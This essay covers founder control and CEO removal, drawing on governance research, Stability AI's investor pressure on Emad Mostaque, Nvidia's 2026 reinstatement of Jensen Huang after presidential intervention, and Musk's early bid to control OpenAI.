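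Murati's public statements changed the most. In March 2024 her lawyer said that the board's decision had perplexed her, and she told staff that she and Altman had "a strong and productive partnership". In testimony for the 2026 trial, Bloomberg reported, she said that Altman did not always tell the truth, but she did not say that the board should have dismissed him.

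## Founder control, investor pressure and the Stability AI resignation

Altman had little formal protection against dismissal, with one of six board votes and no shares in the nonprofit. Founders of ordinary companies can protect themselves much better, and some hold so many votes that nobody else can remove them. Emad Mostaque had this control at Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned in March 2024 even though his largest investors, who wanted him out, lacked the votes to dismiss him.

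### Where founder control comes from

Founder control means that a founder has enough votes or board seats to prevent others from removing them. The simplest way to have it is to own a majority of the ordinary shares, which lets the founder choose the directors.

Founders tend to lose their voting majority as they sell shares to raise money. Shares with extra votes postpone the loss. If a founder keeps 20 of every 100 shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder has 200 of 280 votes, or 71%. With ten-vote shares, a founder needs slightly more than 9% of the shares for a majority. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with shares of this kind.

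A founder can also have the right to appoint directors. A founder who can fill three of five board seats can block their own dismissal even after selling most of their shares, as long as those three directors stay loyal.

### How often founders are replaced

Most founders of American start-ups do not run them for long. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analyzed 212 such companies formed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Within three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. Only 40% still had the job in the fourth year, and fewer than 25% led their company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Boards initiated 73% of founder replacements, according to STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a recorded talk by Wasserman.

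Success can hasten a founder's replacement as CEO. Wasserman's 2003 study of 202 Internet companies, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, found that finishing the product and raising a round of money both make replacement more likely. Once the product is finished, the company needs salespeople and managers, whom an engineer may not know how to lead. New investors often want board seats.

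Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats over two large rounds of financing. When the company needed another round, the board replaced him with an experienced manager, who sold Wily for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have done as well, but he regretted the early decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he made sure to keep control of the board.

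In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) measured what founders like Cirne give up. He surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups between 2005 and 2012 and scored each from 0 to 2. A company got one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and inside executives held more than half of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. The reductions compound, so if a company scoring 0 is worth $100 million, a similar one scoring 2 would be worth roughly $61 million to $69 million.

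These figures do not prove that founder control destroys value. A founder who cannot attract investors will keep every board seat. Wasserman partly addressed this by comparing each company that answered more than one survey with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between good and bad start-ups. But a company whose prospects suddenly improve may also attract investors who demand seats, and he did not assume that the effect runs in only one direction.

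### What happens after a founder goes

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017), Ewens and Marx tried to isolate the effect of replacing a founder. They collected data on 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse, but investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. At different times, fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. Where enforcement became stricter, investors had more trouble hiring an experienced outsider and so replaced fewer founders, and this drop had little to do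 with how the companies were doing.

Measured this way, replacing a founder made an IPO or an attractive acquisition more likely. The effect was larger for founders in top executive jobs, and replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether. The method assumes that non-compete laws affect a start-up's success only through founder replacement, which is a strong assumption because the same laws affect how easily a company can hire engineers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) similarly reports that prominent investors make a start-up more likely to replace its chief executive, and that performance improves afterward.

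Other studies are less encouraging. In Chen's (2021) study of 4,172 Danish start-ups, *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, although those that survived grew considerably faster. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes a study of 33,000 American start-ups from 1990 to 2015, some of which lost a founder to an unexpected early death. Those that lost a founder became less likely to change their industry or location, which the researchers took as a sign that they had become stuck.

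*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper based on US Census records, also uses founders' early deaths. Losing a founder significantly increased employee turnover, and the effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups. It was also stronger among employees who had worked with the founder for longer, so the authors think employees adapt to a founder over time.

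A death is a better guide to an abrupt dismissal than to a planned replacement, because nobody has chosen a successor. OpenAI's directors, who expected no strong reaction from employees, would have benefited from knowing this result.

### Why boards seldom dismiss a chief executive

*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and for which replacing one is costly. From how rarely boards of big American companies dismiss their chief executives, Taylor estimated that the average board behaved as if a replacement would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

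That figure is a minimum. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives Taylor's fuller estimate, based on departures between 1970 and 2006, when boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year. Directors acted as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion, but only $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, recruitment and disruption. Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning the personal burden on directors, such as stress or the loss of a friend, that shareholders don't share. In his model, removing entrenchment would raise the dismissal rate from 2% to 13% a year and shareholder value by 3%.

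The $1 billion is what remains after Taylor's model accounts for everything else, so an error elsewhere in the model would distort it. The figure also varies widely. Entrenchment was close to zero among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, possibly because their directors care more about their public reputations.

Boards may have become tougher since then. The data firm exechange estimated in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) that companies forced out 39.8% of the chief executives who left in 2025, up from 18.7% in 2017. These are shares of departures, while Taylor's 2% is a share of all chief executives. If one chief executive in ten leaves in a given year, 39.8% of departures is about 4% of all chief executives. exechange also uses its own scoring model to decide which exits were forced, so its figures and Taylor's are not strictly comparable.

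### How success weakens a board

A chief executive can become entrenched without being friends with the directors. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach showed in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) how a board that behaves sensibly can still come to supervise a successful chief executive less closely.

Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe how a chief executive's performance affects the board's independence. The board sees how the company has performed and revises its opinion of the chief executive. It can then hire a replacement or bargain with the current chief executive over pay and board membership. Later the directors decide whether to make the effort to investigate the chief executive's ability further, and a more independent board is more likely to do so. Further information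 can only increase the risk of dismissal, so the chief executive wants a less independent board. A chief executive who has done better than a likely successor would do can demand such concessions, but one with a poor record cannot get a less independent board.

The directors would rather concede some independence than pay a higher salary. They think their level of independence is already about right, so giving up a little does little harm, while every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar.

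Suppose a chief executive can extract concessions that cost the board $1 million, and would pay $100,000 for each percentage point by which the chance of an investigation falls. Let the board's cost of giving up x points be x² × $10,000:

| Points given up | Total cost to the board | Cost of the last point | Value of the last point to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
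| 4 | $160,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $250,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | $360,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |

The two sides should stop at five points, because the sixth costs the board more than it is worth to the chief executive. The board then pays the remaining $750,000 as salary. The chief executive gets benefits worth $1.25 million instead of $1 million in salary, and the board is no worse off. If the new board thinks its reduced independence is about right, another good year could lead to another five points.

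Adams and her colleagues cite several studies that support the model. One found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had been in office longer or owned more shares. *CEO-board dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) followed companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive takes over and then falls during that person's tenure, especially after good performance.

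However, Graham and colleagues found that tenure has a small effect, much weaker than the tendency of boards to stay as they are. They also found that share prices rise when powerful chief executives die in office. Investors apparently think these executives had stayed too long, which is hard to reconcile with a bargain in which the board gave up only as much as the chief executive was worth.

OpenAI's board also became less independent while the company was succeeding, but that was because the directors could not agree on whom to appoint. The model better describes cases where investors compete to back a popular founder and may accept weak board rights to be able to invest.

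### Four earlier removals

Steve Jobs co-founded Apple but did not control it. He owned about 11% of the shares in 1985, when he fell out with John Sculley, the chief executive he had helped recruit from Pepsi two years earlier. Both men appealed to the directors, who backed Sculley despite Jobs's standing as a founder. Jobs lost control of the Macintosh division in May, and the employees did not revolt. He stayed on for a few months as chairman with no real duties, then left in September to start another computer company.

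Travis Kalanick was much better protected at Uber, the ride-hailing company. He had shares with extra votes, and in 2016 he gained the right to fill three additional board seats. After months of scandal over Uber's workplace culture, five large investors demanded his immediate resignation in a letter in June 2017. Together they held about 40% of the votes, too few to remove him, but Kalanick resigned within hours. The investors could have opposed him publicly for months while Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would need to raise more money. He kept his appointment rights, and that September he used them to appoint two directors without consulting the rest of the board.

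Adam Neumann's votes gave him even firmer control of WeWork, which rented out office space. But the company was spending far more than it earned and relying on an IPO in September 2019 to raise several billion dollars and unlock a $6 billion loan. Investors who read its filings objected to its losses and to Neumann's dealings with the company. The valuation under discussion fell from $47 billion to as little as $10 billion, and WeWork postponed the offering. SoftBank, its largest investor, wanted Neumann to leave. He stepped down on 24 September and gave up most of his extra votes. In October SoftBank took control through a rescue that included a very large payout for Neumann, whose votes had given him something to sell.

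Arthur T. Demoulas was chief executive of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain his grandfather had started, but a rival branch of the family held 50.5% of the shares and controlled the board. In June 2014 the board dismissed him. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, and customers joined a boycott that left the stores almost empty. By late August the majority owners had agreed to sell their shares to his side of the family for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned. Employees and customers had no votes, but they put pressure on the majority to sell by reducing the value of its shares each day the protest continued.

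Demoulas was less successful in his next dispute with the board. It suspended him in May 2025, accusing him of resisting its oversight and planning another work stoppage. His side denied the accusations and called the suspension a hostile takeover. The board dismissed him that September. His three sisters, who had supported him in 2014, now owned about 60% of the company and backed the board. Some employees and customers protested, but there was no stoppage like the one in 2014. Despite his popularity in 2014, Demoulas had no permanent hold over the company because he still owned less than a third of it.

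### Stability AI's votes and money

Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, co-founded Stability AI in 2019. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes how quickly investors committed money. About ten days after the trial release of Stability AI's image generator in August 2022, a member of the investment team at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days, Mostaque was telling people he had an offer. By 19 September, Coatue, the venture capital firm Lightspeed and others had invested $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million only weeks before.

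The investors had time to examine the company. They reviewed its revenue, talked to customers and ran a background check on Mostaque, but they did not get control. Mostaque owned at least 75% of the shares, according to filings cited in Bloomberg's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024). If the $1 billion valuation included the new money, the investors in that round got only about 10% between them.

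Under British company law, shareholders with a simple majority of the votes can remove a director, and those with 75% can usually rewrite the company's constitution. With a holding of this size, Mostaque could have replaced the directors if they had dismissed him, and had the new board reappoint him.

But the company needed a great deal of money. *Instability at Stability AI*, which draws on reporting by Forbes, states that Stability projected $11 million in revenue for 2023 against $153 million in costs. At that rate, the entire $101 million would have lasted about eight and a half months. Renting computing power alone cost $99 million a year. Stability's finances had improved by early 2024, when it was spending $8 million a month and monthly revenue had risen from $3 million in November to $5.4 million in February. These figures cannot all describe the same period, since $99 million a year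 is more than $8 million a month for computing alone, but all of them show Stability spending more than it earned.

Stability AI's competitors had richer partners. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, while Stability had to keep persuading new investors to pay its bills.

### The investors' campaign

Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined Stability's board after the investment and helped hire senior managers. By the end of January 2023, little more than four months after the deal closed, he had told the company that it should find a new chief executive. Former employees described a business without structure or a settled strategy. Mostaque said it would have been "weird" for such a young research company to have a defined business strategy. He also blamed a culture clash and some poor hires.

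The investors asked Mostaque to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, though he disputes that a valuation was formally discussed. Several venture capital firms met the company, but none invested. A former employee recalled that Mostaque kept promising a "data room", a collection of confidential documents for possible investors, but that it never appeared. Mostaque said that existing and strategic investors who asked for access had received it, and that others had not because no formal fundraising had begun.

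In June 2023 Forbes published allegations that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and Stability's partnerships, which he vehemently denied (Fortune, 2024). The following month co-founder Cyrus Hodes sued him, alleging that Mostaque had misled him into selling a 15% stake for $100 (Fortune, 2024). Lightspeed then told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by how little cash the company had and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions.

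That autumn, Lightspeed's partner gave up his role as a board observer, and Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October. A person familiar with the matter attributed Coatue's exit to a conflict of interest over a new investment by the chipmaker Intel. Coatue could not easily sell its shares in a private company, so its only option was still what Hirschman called voice. On 24 October it wrote to Stability's leadership, calling on Mostaque to resign and the company to explore a sale. It also asked for details of what Stability was paying Mostaque, two other executives and his wife, Zehra Qureshi, who had worked there, and it wanted non-executive directors to approve such payments in future. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved them.

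Coatue had no way to enforce its demands. Mostaque told Fortune that he had a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism to remove him. After the investors left, the board consisted of Mostaque, two of his executives and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor. Stability would have scored 2, the highest degree of founder control on Wasserman's scale.

The letter still damaged Stability when Bloomberg reported it in November, because potential buyers and investors learned that one of the company's largest backers had lost confidence in its chief executive. The story, which Fortune (2023) also carried, revealed that Stability had held early talks with several companies about a sale. Another investor told Fortune that relations rarely sour so badly so soon after a $100 million funding round.

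### The resignation and its explanations

Intel and the server maker Supermicro invested in Stability around the end of 2023, so the company could still raise some money despite the investors' campaign. But senior people kept leaving, for various reasons. Ed Newton-Rex, who led work on audio models, resigned because he disagreed with the company's position on using copyrighted work for training. In March 2024, Robin Rombach and other researchers behind Stable Diffusion also left. SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) describes a wave of executive departures and money troubles before Mostaque resigned.

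Stability announced his resignation late on Friday 22 March. UKTN's *Stability AI CEO resigns amid senior staff exodus* (2024) reports that he also left the board. Chief operating officer Shan Shan Wong and chief technology officer Christian Laforte became interim co-chief executives. The company had no permanent successor ready, which suggests nobody had planned the change long in advance.

Mostaque presented his resignation as his own choice. VentureBeat's *Stability AI founder and CEO Emad Mostaque resigns* quotes posts in which he wrote that "the concentration of power in AI is bad for us all" and that he had stepped down to fix this "at Stability & elsewhere". He pointed out that his shares gave him a majority of the board's votes. He later told Fortune that he had spent about a month thinking about leaving, that nobody tells you how hard it is to be a chief executive, and that there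 were "better CEOs than me to scale a business".

Mostaque was right that nobody had voted him out. His wish to work on decentralized AI may have been sincere, but it doesn't explain why he left that week. His remarks about the strain of the job are more convincing, because they fit what employees said about him and don't especially flatter him. They are also compatible with the investors' account, since a year of failed fundraising and public criticism would wear down most people.

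### Pressure without votes

Stability's investors could not force Mostaque to leave, but they could make staying worth less to him. Suppose a founder owns 75% of a company with four months of cash left. If he resigns, new investors will fund the company on terms that leave him with shares worth $40 million. If he stays, his shares will be worth $600 million if he raises the money himself and nothing if he fails. A founder who cares only about money should stay as long as he thinks his chance of success is above about 7% ($40 million divided by $600 million).

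These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why founders hold on for so long and how investors without votes can change their minds. Even while the founder keeps every vote, existing investors can refuse to put in more money, give the founder a poor reference, or let it become known that they want a change. A refusal worries new investors, who usually ask why. Each of these actions lowers the founder's chance of raising money. Employees who hold shares make a similar calculation and start to leave, which lowers the chance further.

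This method is expensive for the investors because it also lowers the value of their own shares. It is also hard to tell from it how much they contributed to Mostaque's departure from Stability. Given its costs and revenue, the company might have run short of money even if Coatue had kept supporting it, and better financial controls might have kept both Coatue and Lightspeed on the board. The investors' opposition probably hastened Mostaque's departure more than it caused it.

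Stability's fundraising after Mostaque resigned is the strongest evidence that his presence had become an obstacle to raising money. In June 2024, the company appointed Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive and raised about $80 million from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed. One investor had told Fortune in March that new backers were unlikely to come in even without Mostaque.

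Mostaque still held a controlling stake when he resigned, so for a while he could have replaced the board. Bloomberg reported from corporate filings that he had given up control by October 2024. The new investors may have insisted on this, since few people would put $80 million into a company whose former chief executive could dismiss the new one, but the filings do not establish whether they did.

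A founder whose company is profitable is much harder for investors to pressure. Many of Meta's outside shareholders have voted for years to end Zuckerberg's extra voting power, but he has ignored them because Meta funds its work from profits and does not need them to buy more shares.

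## Nvidia's reversal in November 2026

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the American chipmaker Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, had far less voting power than Zuckerberg. He owned only a few percent of Nvidia's shares, and its board could replace him. In November 2026 he resigned over his personal conduct. The board publicly ruled out his return, but six days later, after President Donald Trump intervened, it announced that it was taking him back.

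The laboratories that build the most advanced AI models depend on Nvidia. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) explains that the company dominates the market for the chips that train and run these models, and that it has invested in many of its own customers. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026, according to *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026). Whoever runs Nvidia therefore has some say in how much computing power AI developers can get and which of them can afford it.

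### The resignation and the return

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board said it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive. US officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese spy, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped divert Nvidia's advanced chips to China in breach of US export controls. News reports also alleged that Huang had a relationship with an employee who reported to him.

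Huang admitted to having been unfaithful to his wife but disputes that the woman is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). China's government also denies it, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. The board had reason to investigate even if Huang had broken no law, because a foreign intelligence service can target a chief executive without his knowing.

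On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. On a call with investors five days later, Jones attributed the resignation to "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Kahl (2026) in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*. Huang had said he would be "honored" to return if the company asked, but Jones told the investors that the directors had no plans to give him his job back.

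On Sunday 22 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and they announced the decision the next morning. Nvidia said the directors had met him several times and were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead, which suggests that his candor had been one of their doubts. The company did not publish what he had told them. It also said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk.

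Jones remained chair, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. The board promised that its independent directors would finish investigating the suspected intelligence effort. It had also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and it began looking for Nvidia's first chief compliance officer.

The board could have learned more by waiting. Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December, ten days after his return. He apologized for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but lawmakers signaled that they would keep investigating, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The US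 Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

### The pressures on the board

Nvidia's shares fell 12% to 14% when the market opened on 12 November but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They fell more steeply the following week, when other AI stocks were also falling.

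Many technology founders, including Musk, lobbied for Huang. According to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), Paul Graham wrote that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech." Graham's remark was unfair to Jones, who had run Synopsys, which makes chip-design software.

Customers' opinions are hard to interpret because Nvidia also funds some of these customers. Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia would support the rest of the AI industry less without Huang. A start-up that relies on this support has good reason to want him back, even if Nvidia's stockholders would do better with a chief executive who invested less in customers. Altman, whose company buys from Nvidia and receives money from it, declined to say whether Huang should return.

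A petition for Huang's reinstatement had nearly 200,000 signatures by 18 November. Many current and former employees signed it, but so did investors and other supporters. There are no reports that Nvidia's staff threatened to quit in large numbers, as OpenAI's staff had, so the petition showed that Huang was popular but did not put the company's operations at risk.

Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday 22 November, hours before the vote. Basu (2026) reports in *Nvidia's one-man board* that Trump also joined that day's board meeting by phone and that, according to one source, he pushed harder for the reinstatement than Huang did. Trump would not confirm the call but said he "was represented at the board".

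Trump and Nvidia describe the president's influence differently. Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*), and told CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia presented the decision as the board's own and acknowledged only the government's advice on national security. Huang publicly thanked employees, shareholders, industry leaders and business partners for their support, but not the president.

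Trump stood to gain from claiming credit, and the directors from appearing independent. The order of events fits Trump's account better. The petition and much of the lobbying were already under way when Jones ruled out Huang's return on 17 November. By the following Sunday, the share price had fallen much further and the government had offered its assurance. It is hard to say whether the price or the assurance mattered more, partly because the price also influenced Trump. When CNBC asked whether the market had affected his thinking, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

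### The government's assurance

Trump could offer the directors assurance on national security, which no investor could. In the interview reprinted in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said they had asked for it and that "with everything we know, we gave them assurance".

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks this was probably one of the deciding factors. She told Rogelberg (2026) in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* that the directors might have been personally liable for oversight failures if they had not pushed Huang to resign. Once they were no longer legally vulnerable, she said, his return "became inevitable".

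Lipton's explanation is persuasive, but the assurance gave the directors less protection than immunity would have. A president's assurance would not stop stockholders from suing, Congress from investigating or a later administration from taking another view. If stockholders did sue, the directors could say they had asked the best-informed party and relied on its answer.

The directors also had no way to check the assurance. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an informed agent usually gets its way with an uninformed principal, fits this case well. The board had the right to decide, but the intelligence reports were held by the government, whose head had already said publicly what he wanted.

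Trump also held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, Gioino reports. The White House says that outside advisers manage his holdings without his direction. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, sees a risk that officials will favor policies that raise the value of shares they own. There is no evidence that Trump acted for this reason, but a director weighing his advice would have had to consider that possibility.

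No public account describes an explicit threat to Nvidia. Trump may not have needed one, because his administration decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China and was already criminally investigating sales of its chips. He praised the directors for not resisting and said it would have been "a disaster" if they had.

### What the share price can measure

Nvidia's shares opened at $165.57 on 23 November, up 33%, which implies a previous close of about $124.50 and a gain of about $41 a share. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so its market value rose by about $985 billion. By the end of the day the gain was nearly 31%, or about $925 billion.

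The increase reflects how much investors' expectations changed over one weekend, so it is not a measure of the value of Huang's leadership. Besides learning who would run the company, investors learned that the president considered Nvidia's success important to the American economy and that the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. They could reasonably expect easier treatment over export licenses and investigations, which would be valuable under any chief executive. If Trump had announced the same support for Kress, the shares might also have risen.

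Huang's return also ended the search for a successor and the prospect of a long fight between the board and his supporters. Appointing a credible permanent successor would have removed some of that uncertainty too.

The increase also leaves out part of Huang's value, because people had speculated for days that he might return and Friday's price already included some chance of it. If $12 of the $41 came from expected government favor and another $12 from relief that the uncertainty was over, $17 would be left for Huang himself. If investors had already given him a one-in-three chance of returning, that $17 would be only two-thirds of his value, and the full amount would be $25.50 a share, or about $610 billion. These assumptions are invented, and different ones could produce a figure well below $300 billion or above $1 trillion.

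The fall of only 4% by midday on 12 November is another reason for caution. If Huang accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's value, his resignation should have cost investors far more, unless they had largely expected it or thought he would soon return. The later decline coincided with reports of the SEC investigation as well as the board's refusal to reinstate him. Studies of founders who die unexpectedly avoid some of these problems, because a death seldom coincides with a promise of government support.

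The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5% on the day of Huang's return. Nvidia's shares accounted for part of that increase, but other companies gained too. Investors may have thought Huang was important to the whole AI industry, or concluded that the government would step in when AI stocks fell. Basu calls the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry".

Nvidia's share price is good evidence that stockholders welcomed the decision, which matters because the company's directors work for them. But it is a poor measure of whether the decision was safe, because much of the harm would fall on people who own no Nvidia shares if advanced chips or secrets reached a foreign military.

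### Comparison with OpenAI in 2023

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | Dismissal | Resignation |
| Whom the directors served | The nonprofit's mission | Stockholders |
| Main pressure to reverse | Employees' threat to quit and Microsoft's job offer | Share price and the president |
| Time until the return | 5 days | 11 days |
| Directors who left | Three of the four who had acted | None announced on the day |

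Unlike OpenAI's directors, Nvidia's could not argue that investors' losses were not their main concern, and their stockholders can vote them out. Changing course because the company had lost so much value was therefore closer to their ordinary duty than it would have been at OpenAI.

Huang's resignation may have differed from a dismissal mostly in form. Trump said that the board had forced Huang to leave, and Lipton also assumes that it did. But the resignation made a return easier, because Nvidia's directors could reappoint him without withdrawing a formal decision to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had publicly declared that they had no confidence in Altman.

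Nvidia's board also avoided several of the mistakes that critics blame OpenAI's directors for. It had an experienced interim chief executive who publicly accepted the job, it gave a reason within days, and it had ordered an investigation. It still reversed itself, which weakens the argument that OpenAI's board would have won if it had acted more competently. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's directors did not face a president who wanted Altman back.

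### How experts judged the board

Governance specialists criticized both the president and the directors. Lipton called the episode part of the administration's "penchant for interfering directly with corporate management decisions", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University called the wider practice "Presidentialism". The danger is that a chief executive close to the president can escape the board's supervision. One prominent expert saw a "lack of courage" in the rehiring, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*.

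Kahl blames the directors for having let Nvidia become so identified with its founder that they could not offer investors a credible alternative. Nvidia had no clear succession plan, and up to 60 people reported directly to Huang. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a board gradually supervises a very successful chief executive less.

The board's public defenders were mostly investors and founders. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back". Lipton's legal analysis offers a better defense, although she was explaining the decision rather than endorsing it. The directors had good reason to want Huang out while his position might expose Nvidia to a security scandal, and they could reconsider once the government told them the risk was acceptable.

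That defense is a better argument for reconsidering the decision than for reversing it so quickly. The directors could have said they were willing to take Huang back once their independent committee had reported, with Kress in charge until then. This would have calmed at least some investors and let the directors see evidence that didn't come from an administration campaigning for his return. But the shares might have kept falling in the meantime, and Trump might not have accepted the delay.

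## Departures that created rival laboratories

Altman and Huang got their jobs back, but others who lost disputes at OpenAI left and founded competitors. By 2026, four companies led by former OpenAI leaders were competing with it for researchers, computing power and investors: Musk's xAI, Dario Amodei's Anthropic, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab.

### What counts as a split

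A split is a departure in which people who lost, or expected to lose, an internal fight set up a competitor. It differs from a dismissal, in which the company decides that someone must go, and from an ordinary job change, which may involve no fight. Steve Jobs's exit from Apple in 1985 was a split because he started a competitor after losing a fight with John Sculley. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 after losing trust in the company's leaders, but his departure was a job change because he joined Anthropic, which already existed.

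The categories can overlap. If OpenAI's directors had refused to reinstate Altman in November 2023 and he had started the company he was reportedly pitching to investors, his departure would have been both a dismissal and a split. Whether someone "expected to lose" is also hard to establish, because departing executives rarely say so.

### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. Musk, who by his own account had given about 70% of the cash donations, agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that a for-profit company was the next step. They negotiated for about six weeks over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive. In messages that OpenAI published in December 2024, his go-between, Shivon Zilis, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%.

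In an email that September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 members, and on a board of 16 his four seats would give him 25% of the votes.

However, adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked it. Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors and could have kept that majority until he chose to give it up. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk may not have planned this, since he wrote in the same email that he was "super tired".

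On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also rejected his argument that their greatest power was their ability to leave, writing that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Six years later OpenAI's staff won by threatening to leave, so Musk was right about the power of a whole workforce at that stage. Sutskever and Brockman may still be right about individuals, or about a company closer to AGI.

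Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two men firmly committed to stay. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he then asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement, which normally bars people from recruiting former colleagues. The others never accepted these terms, which would have given him more votes and made it harder for them to leave. They also rejected his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. He resigned in February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work.

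Musk says Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. In another entry that year he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

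OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts. It argues that Brockman was worrying about whether to accept Musk's terms, and that he and Sutskever refused them because a promise to remain a nonprofit might have turned out to be a lie. It acknowledges that they considered removing Musk from the board but says they decided against it, partly because Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong. Brockman also testified about a 2017 meeting at which Musk's co-founders refused to give him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he told the jury, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

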